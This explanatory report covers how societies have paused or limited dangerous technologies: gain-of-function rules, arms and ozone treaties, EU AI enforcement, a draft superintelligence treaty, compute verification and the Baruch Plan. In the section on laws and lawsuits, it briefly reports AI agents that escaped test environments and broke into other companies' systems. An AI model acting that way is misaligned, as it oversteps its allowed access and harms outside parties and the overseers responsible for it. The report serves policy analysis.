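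In January 2012, while the board was still objecting, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day halt. It lasted a year. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, it ended the month before the US government released new rules in February 2013. The researchers gave up less than those who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974, because the two leading teams had already done the alarming experiments, and they published the results during the halt.

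Accidents in 2014 made people more worried about leaks. Dozens of workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October the White House imposed its pause on funding for the riskiest influenza, SARS and MERS experiments. Nature's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the government's advisers expected to finish their recommendations within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. It stopped 21 projects at first, and the NIH later let ten continue. After December 2017 the health department reviewed the riskiest proposals one by one. By 2019 it had approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier without publishing its reasons.

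The Covid pandemic revived the issue, partly because the United States had helped pay for experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. In May 2024 the White House expanded the range of studies that needed special review, though by less than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). On 5 May 2025, the day before the new rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace them and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

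The NIH then told its researchers, in a notice quoted by the University of Maine, that it would end such funding in countries of concern and suspend it elsewhere. By July 2025 it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis studies among them. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year. Most of these studies looked for genes that help the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some tried to weaken it. An NIH official had reportedly added nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's reviewers judged them safe, and had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

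The suspensions lasted longer than planned because the White House missed its deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The United States Government previously relied largely on lists of dangerous microbes. Its new policy instead describes seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible, changing which animals it can infect, or making it resistant to treatment. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. If an outcome is merely possible, an independent body has to review the project first. Scientists must declare in writing which category their work falls into, and each year the body can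 audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists report no problem. A scientist who unexpectedly produces something dangerous has to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A list can't cover an organism that nobody has made yet, so the change makes sense. But scientists can't always tell whether the new rules cover their work. For example, researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test a vaccine, and this changes which animals the virus can infect. A scientist who fails to recognise a dangerous project may lose all federal funding, which is much more than they would lose by avoiding the subject. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too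 restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a news service on infectious disease, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

In mid-November 2026 researchers were still waiting for the NIH to explain how it would apply the policy, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes. Research that the NIH had already flagged remained on hold. The order has therefore halted that research for about 18 months, and its visible effects so far are mostly drawbacks. It may also have prevented an accident, but nobody can tell whether it did.

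### Technologies that nobody built

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes his search for examples less familiar than the disputes over nuclear power and risky virology. He has collected about 160 candidate cases from documented history of technologies, from weaving to weapons, that people delayed, declined to build or abandoned. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet.

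Technologies have repeatedly been slowed by fear of them, but also by cost, rivalry between officials, treaties, public pressure, and earlier investments that drew money elsewhere. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A vague or misunderstood law can evidently slow a technology as effectively as a clear one, sometimes when nobody intended to stop it.

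Many of the cases do not involve deliberate restraint. Weavers worked for some five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up a loom, apparently because nobody thought of it before 1733. Electric cars were about as common as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, until buyers came to prefer petrol. In the early 1990s, the US military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. Sponsors often drop research that disappoints them, whether or not they think it is dangerous.

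Maas argues that his list probably misses many cases, because weapons that nobody built leave few records, while people remember failed arms treaties. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. *Technologies in Decline* similarly criticizes researchers for studying the rise of technologies and neglecting their fall. But a search for restraint is also biased, because people looking for examples will find them, and officials who cancelled an expensive failure have good reason to say later that they acted on principle.

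The list also can't show how often restraint happens, because nobody knows how many technologies people seriously considered. Its 160 cases would be 16 percent of 1,000 technologies but only 0.16 percent of 100,000. Even a few sound cases, though, refute the claim that states always build whatever would give them an advantage. For AI, Maas points out that several conditions that helped in the past are weak or missing. Past projects were easier to abandon when one institution controlled them, when the public disliked them, or when they needed many years of work before anyone could profit, whereas AI companies sell each intermediate version.

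### Laws and lawsuits against AI

The European Union has the strongest enforcement powers in a general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A company might pay that for a few months' lead, but losing its European customers would hurt it much more.

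The Commission's first large test may concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from 4 December, said the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the law applies mainly to products on the market, and the break-ins happened before any product was on sale.

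Limits on sales would still slow AI development somewhat, because sales help pay for new models and customers find faults that testers miss. The effect would probably be weaker than it was for reactors, because a company can learn a great deal from a model it uses only internally, including how to build the next one. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much limits on deployment would slow the development of dangerous systems.

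In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Critics say its definitions are too broad, as the title of a Reason magazine article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), suggests. In November Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the danger more directly, but leading companies already use AI for much of their programming and research, so Congress would have to decide how much automation to allow. Enforcement could also be difficult because, unlike a reactor under construction, a data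 centre training a new AI model may be hard for an inspector to distinguish from one updating a search engine.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to stop them from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity.

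A court order against all five companies would make them all stop, which none of them will do alone, and it would not need a vote in Congress. But judges are used to deciding whether a business has cheated or injured somebody, and may hesitate to halt an industry because of a disaster that has not happened. Even a failed suit could discourage chief executives from giving warnings, because their lawyers will advise against it if plaintiffs can use those warnings as evidence.

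### Whether the work moves abroad

Opponents of a national limit often say the work will move to another country. Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that this happens less than people expect. A centre of innovation needs skilled people, investors, reliable courts and customers, and these are hard to rebuild elsewhere. When American nuclear engineering stagnated, no other country took the lead and advanced quickly. A new Chinese molten-salt reactor, for example, is based on one that ran in Tennessee in the 1960s. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective.

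Some research does move abroad. The Harvard insulin team went to England in the 1970s, and the biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge after President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells in 2001. Both went to a rich country with good laboratories and somewhat different rules. Research can also move more slowly, as when China took up reactor designs that had been abandoned elsewhere decades earlier.

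Movement abroad doesn't always cancel the benefit of a limit. Suppose that a country stops all its dangerous research and a fraction $m$ of it restarts elsewhere. If the work abroad is $k$ times as dangerous, the total danger falls as long as

$$mk < 1.$$

If 30 percent of the work moves abroad, a national limit still reduces the danger unless foreign laboratories are more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as domestic ones. A funder can reduce the share that moves by applying the same conditions abroad. The NIH paid for some of Fouchier's work in Rotterdam, so an American rule could affect a Dutch laboratory.

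AI is a harder case because researchers can work remotely and anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it to another country in hours. According to one reply to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a company can build and sell an AI system within about a year, so politicians will see the economic benefits much sooner than they did with nuclear power and find it harder to vote for strict limits. Heninger answers the general worry by pointing out that leading models need a lot of computing power, and that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. American prosecutors also have wide powers over people and businesses abroad.

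These are good reasons to think that a company could not escape an American limit by opening an office on an island with no AI law. They apply less to China, which already has its own laboratories, engineers and customers, so Chinese developers could continue without any American researchers moving there.

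## International agreements to stop or limit a technology

An American law cannot stop a Chinese laboratory, but the two governments could agree to stop laboratories in both countries. No court or police force can enforce such an agreement, so each government has to believe that the other will comply, or that it could detect the other's cheating early enough to respond.

An agreement to stop or limit a technology has to define what it forbids, and the forbidden activity must leave traces that other countries can observe to verify compliance. Countries also need a reason to join, and the response to violations must make cheating not worth the risk. If an agreement is weak on one of these requirements, that limits what it can do on the others. In 1963, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground,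 because underground tests were hard to detect.

Three later treaties handled these problems very differently.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Getting nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Germs and toxins with no peaceful purpose | Making and using listed chemicals |
| What others can observe | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | Little that differs from medical research | Factory output, trade and the air itself |
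| Who checks | International inspectors | Nobody with a right to inspect | Governments report data, and scientists measure the air |
| Why join | Civilian nuclear technology and neighbours' restraint | Rivals' restraint | Trade, payments and the ozone layer |
| Response to violations | Security Council, sanctions | Complaint to the Security Council | Help first, then loss of trading rights |
| Result | Nine nuclear-armed states | A Soviet programme that employed up to 60,000 people | About 99 percent of the chemicals gone |

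### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. The five members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

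IAEA inspectors mostly track nuclear material. The agency estimates that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A country needs large plants to make either. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agency aims to detect the loss of ready-to-use material within about a month, because a country might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon.

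Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first checked only what countries declared, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material, and 144 states had accepted them by June 2025.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves much of the credit, but American promises to defend allies and the high cost of a bomb also helped. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

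Countries without the bomb complain that the five nuclear-armed members of the treaty haven't kept their side of the bargain, which was to work towards disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made deals outside the treaty, but none of the five has disarmed. The treaty's members review it every five years. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the May 2026 conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures over regional issues in 2015 and 2022. In November, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on* that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Members' existing obligations continue after a failed conference, but stricter ones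 become unlikely.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 parties. It bans developing, making or storing germs and toxins without a peaceful justification, so whether an activity is legal depends on its purpose. That purpose can be hard to tell from the equipment, because the fermenters used to grow anthrax for vaccines and for weapons look much alike.

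Counting stocks would not help much either. A single gram of bacteria that doubles 20 times becomes

$$2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000$$

grams, or about a tonne. Many bacteria double in less than an hour, so a country with enough fermenters could destroy its stock before an inspection and replace it within days. The convention has no inspectors in any case. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

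The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, then greatly expanded the weapons programme it had promised to end. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug organisation. The programme employed as many as 60,000 people by some estimates, and one plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in under a year. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

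Countries later spent more than six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Inspections might have missed a small, careful programme, but Soviet officials would have had great trouble explaining to inspectors why a drug organisation that made so few medicines needed so many large fermenters.

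### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. It now has 198 parties. A few companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so those countries risked losing suppliers and customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and rich countries have paid more than $4 billion towards their costs.

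The parties to the Montreal Protocol have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Atmospheric measurements revealed one serious violation without any inspection. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

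People who want the most capable AI system have no comparable substitute, and training a model releases nothing distinctive into the air. The trade restrictions would be easier to adapt to AI, since very few companies can make advanced AI chips.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty, with commentary, that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. The treaty turns the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for a month earlier into rules that governments could verify are being followed.

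Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits the computation used to train it, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal. Training with between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and anything smaller would need none. Developers could use no more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to retrain existing models. These limits are strict, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the $10^{24}$ ceiling by mid-2025.

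Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the ceiling in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or two years. They would reach the $10^{22}$ level in about a week. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and somebody who wants to break them with unregistered chips faces a long wait.

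Registered chips would go into monitored data centres, where their owners could keep using them to run existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Countries outside the treaty would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

Limits on computation are not enough, because researchers keep finding cheaper ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a legal run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what had once taken

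$$3^4 \times 10^{24} = 8.1 \times 10^{25}.$$

The draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or climate modelling.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet want such a treaty, so they outline six stages for reaching one and what would come after. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and shared information. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, before adopting the full treaty. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. Small steps are easier to agree to, but with each year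 they take, there are more chips to find and better algorithms in circulation.

A member suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection with 24 hours' notice, add monitoring, make the member give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy the facilities. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

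The council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. This is a serious flaw, because either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself, as the Soviet Union could at the Security Council. The draft leaves both free to spy on each other and to act alone, so enforcement between them would depend on what each could threaten. A superpower that had decided to leave the agreement also seems unlikely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

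The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption already looks dated, since Anthropic has now declared that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive monitoring.

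### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Under their proposed treaty, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but their timetable schedules the smallest clusters for the second year.

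Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if a government let them in. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain because that is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Tracking works well for new chips but less well for those that have already disappeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A thousand of these chips hidden in one place could reach the treaty's ceiling in 12 days.

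Inspectors also need to know what the registered chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a large model together. Data centres could also keep a log of their work, and inspectors could rerun samples of it to check the log. Rerunning them requires a computing facility that both countries trust with their secrets, and none exists. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they examined need years of development, though more physical access could often make up for missing technology.

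Cheats have two good ways around these checks. They could train one model across many small sites, so that no single site looks important, or use military data centres, where the draft treaty allows less intrusive inspections. Governments have an honest reason to want that exception, because an inspector checking for illegal training might also learn military secrets, but a government that planned to cheat would want it too.

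Research leaves fewer traces than chips do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, half the number the draft treaty would let anyone own without registering. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster. Inspectors who reviewed the code on registered clusters could look for methods they didn't recognise.

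Inspectors could also interview researchers regularly, since Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands matter for frontier AI. Companies could host permanent auditors, as American nuclear plants do. Whistleblowers could receive rewards and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2 billion to people who reported financial crimes. In the Soviet case, a defector revealed more than satellites had, which supports relying on insiders, but he came forward 14 years after the convention took effect.

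Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. That would make a long pause far easier to maintain, but the guess holds only if research needs people. Once AI systems can do the research, someone with hidden chips and a stolen model would need few staff, and perhaps none of them would be tempted to talk. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason.

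Scher lists 28 methods, some of which raise civil liberties concerns, such as lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers. Scher warns that governments could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Detecting a violation of an agreement helps only if the other parties still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that this time can shrink even when everyone complies.

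In Gan's main example, one country leads in AI and another is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because at first 81 percent of its progress comes from learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. If the follower secretly broke an agreed pause, the leader would therefore have 12 months to discover the secret programme and restart its own.

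Suppose both countries honour the pause but keep building data centres, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later the follower starts to cheat, the more computing power it has and the faster it catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if it cheats from the start, 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

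To find out when this breaks the agreement, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. If inspectors discover secret programmes at a rate of $m$ per month, a cheat escapes discovery for $w$ months with probability $e^{-mw}$. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1 \times (1-e^{-mw}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad mw \ge \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383.$$

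The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need. Monitoring costs each of them $27m$, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So $m$ can be at most $1.5/27 \approx 0.0556$, and the time to respond must be at least

$$w = \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.89 \text{ months}.$$

The follower's catch-up time drops below this threshold at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to its members.

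The date changes a great deal with the terms of the treaty and the circumstances of the two countries.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
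| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. Cheaper inspections and plans for a quick restart help more directly. Gan also suggests detection deadlines that tighten over time, or an earlier end date for the pause.

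A simpler remedy is to stop computing power from growing. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time would then stay at 12 months throughout the pause. The draft superintelligence treaty would allow its council to cap chip production and would ban work on better chips. Customers would get less computing power for permitted uses, but a pause of several years probably needs a limit like this. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, for example, proposes that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example.

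Month 18.9 depends on values that Gan chose for illustration, both for the outcomes and for the cost of monitoring, so it is not a forecast. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it includes the financial cost of inspections but not the secrets they might expose. It also assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing power shortens that time too, the agreement may last only until month 12.4. Finally, the model treats being overtaken during the pause as a lasting defeat, although in the same scenario the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first.

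Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. With just enough monitoring to make compliance worthwhile, a country that cheated would still have a 68 percent chance of success, which a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone will not tolerate. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, at more than three times the price either country would accept.

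The threat to restart may not be believable either. If racing has an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe, as in Gan's underlying scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting. Restarting becomes the better choice only after about six months of safety research. On those assumptions, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

### Objections and replies

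Hatz reviewed research on the nuclear comparison and found that critics of an "IAEA for AI" often point to the agency's trouble with enforcement. Inspectors can report a violation, but governments have to act on it, and sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. Inspection rights can also go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

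A treaty can be worth having even if some countries break it, and the NPT is good evidence for that. This argument is weaker for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues themselves compare a single violation to a mass exchange of nuclear weapons, and by that standard a treaty with the NPT's record would have failed four times. A pause could still reduce the danger by making violations slower and rarer, but it could not be the only protection.

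Countries that are behind in AI have reason to think the draft unfair. The United States and China could change the treaty without anyone else's consent. Their companies would keep the powerful models they already have, while a country that had never trained one would be forbidden to start. The Soviet Union rejected similar terms in the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which it saw as a way to preserve America's lead.

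The draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the leading powers would also have to stop. The Montreal Protocol is a partial model for treating other countries better. Instead of the protocol's payments, they could receive cheap access to existing AI and a share of the income from it. But the treaty could not include the protocol's ten-year grace period, because ten years of unrestricted development would defeat its purpose. These countries would therefore need more generous compensation than they received for giving up CFCs, and probably seats on the council.

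The United States or China may refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect this to change once leaders understand the risk. That assumes leaders will come to agree with them. Hatz describes an argument that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. People had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be.

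Supporters can answer that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons while they were bitter enemies. They did not need to trust each other because they could count each other's missiles. A pause that kept the gap between two countries unchanged might also leave each better off than a race would. But in Gan's game, if each country expects the other to race, both will, even though both would prefer the pause. Hotlines and advance notice of large training runs could help change those expectations, and would be useful even without a treaty.

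A halt would not last long without both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

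## A world government with the power to enforce restraint

A world government could enforce its rules on every state, including the most powerful, so no country could refuse a ban on a dangerous technology or withdraw from one later. A treaty, by contrast, binds only the states that join it, and a powerful state can usually leave. Supporters of a world government think some inventions may be too dangerous for anything weaker. Critics fear it could become a tyranny that nobody could escape or overthrow.

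A dominant state can also force others to stop, but its own laboratories would face no outside control. A specialised agency could have coercive powers over one subject, such as uranium, and leave everything else to national governments. Its remit may grow, though, so this may be less safe than it sounds. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy.

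### Russell's case for a monopoly of force

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell considered world government long before nuclear weapons existed. In *Icarus* (1924), he thought the best hope of surviving modern science was for one group, such as the United States, to dominate the world and gradually establish an orderly world government. He added that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable, given how sterile the Roman Empire had been.

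The atomic bomb made him much surer. He argued that states able to make war would eventually do so, and that a promise not to use atomic bombs would not outlast the start of a war, because each side would fear that the other was building them. In November 1945 he also warned the House of Lords that scientists might soon make far more powerful bombs by fusing hydrogen. He could see no lasting protection except an international authority with a monopoly of all the major weapons.

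Russell wanted the United States to use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to create this authority. America and its allies would form a federation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If it refused, they would pressure it, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet Union to give in, but thought that even if it didn't, a war in the late 1940s would be much less destructive than one fought after both sides had large arsenals.

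Russell's argument makes sense only if a later war was close to certain. None has happened in 80 years, which counts against it, though that may partly be luck. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war at between one in three and even. The threat was also weaker than it sounded, because the United States had only around ten bombs in mid-1946, and Soviet troops occupied much of eastern and central Europe.

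Russell dropped the idea of threatening war after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and spent much of the 1950s campaigning for disarmament, though he never gave up on world government. For some years he denied ever having favoured such a threat, then admitted it in a BBC interview in 1959.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest governments have come to Russell's authority was a 1946 American proposal that covered only atomic energy. It began as a report by a group of advisers under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company. Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas.

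The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It rejected a system that relied on inspectors alone, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. Under the proposal, inspectors would have a much easier job, because any uranium mine or dangerous plant in national hands would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own.

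President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept most of the report but added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto it. The Soviet Union responded with its own proposal five days later.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
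|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and dangerous plants | The authority owns them | The authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Checking | Mostly by running the plants | Running the plants, with wide rights to inspect | To be worked out later |
| Punishment | None specified, but a seizure gives others warning | Swift penalties, with no veto | National laws, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up in stages, on a timetable left open | Given up once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |

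The hardest problem was the order of events. Baruch's terms would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet terms would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Either side could reasonably see the other's plan as a trap. The United States made this worse by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

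Removing the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Acheson pointed out that punishing a great power would mean war with or without a veto. The authority would have had no army able to defeat the Soviet Union or the United States, so on this point the plan fell short of a world government.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and never took effect. Hatz describes research that attributes the failure to the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he may not have accepted any terms that would have stopped it.

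The researchers Hatz reviewed still see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which serious people considered ideas that would normally seem naive. One group has revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and applied it to new technologies such as AI, while acknowledging how much sovereignty states would have to give up.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Russell and Baruch worried about a weapon that already existed, while Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes a more general argument about weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

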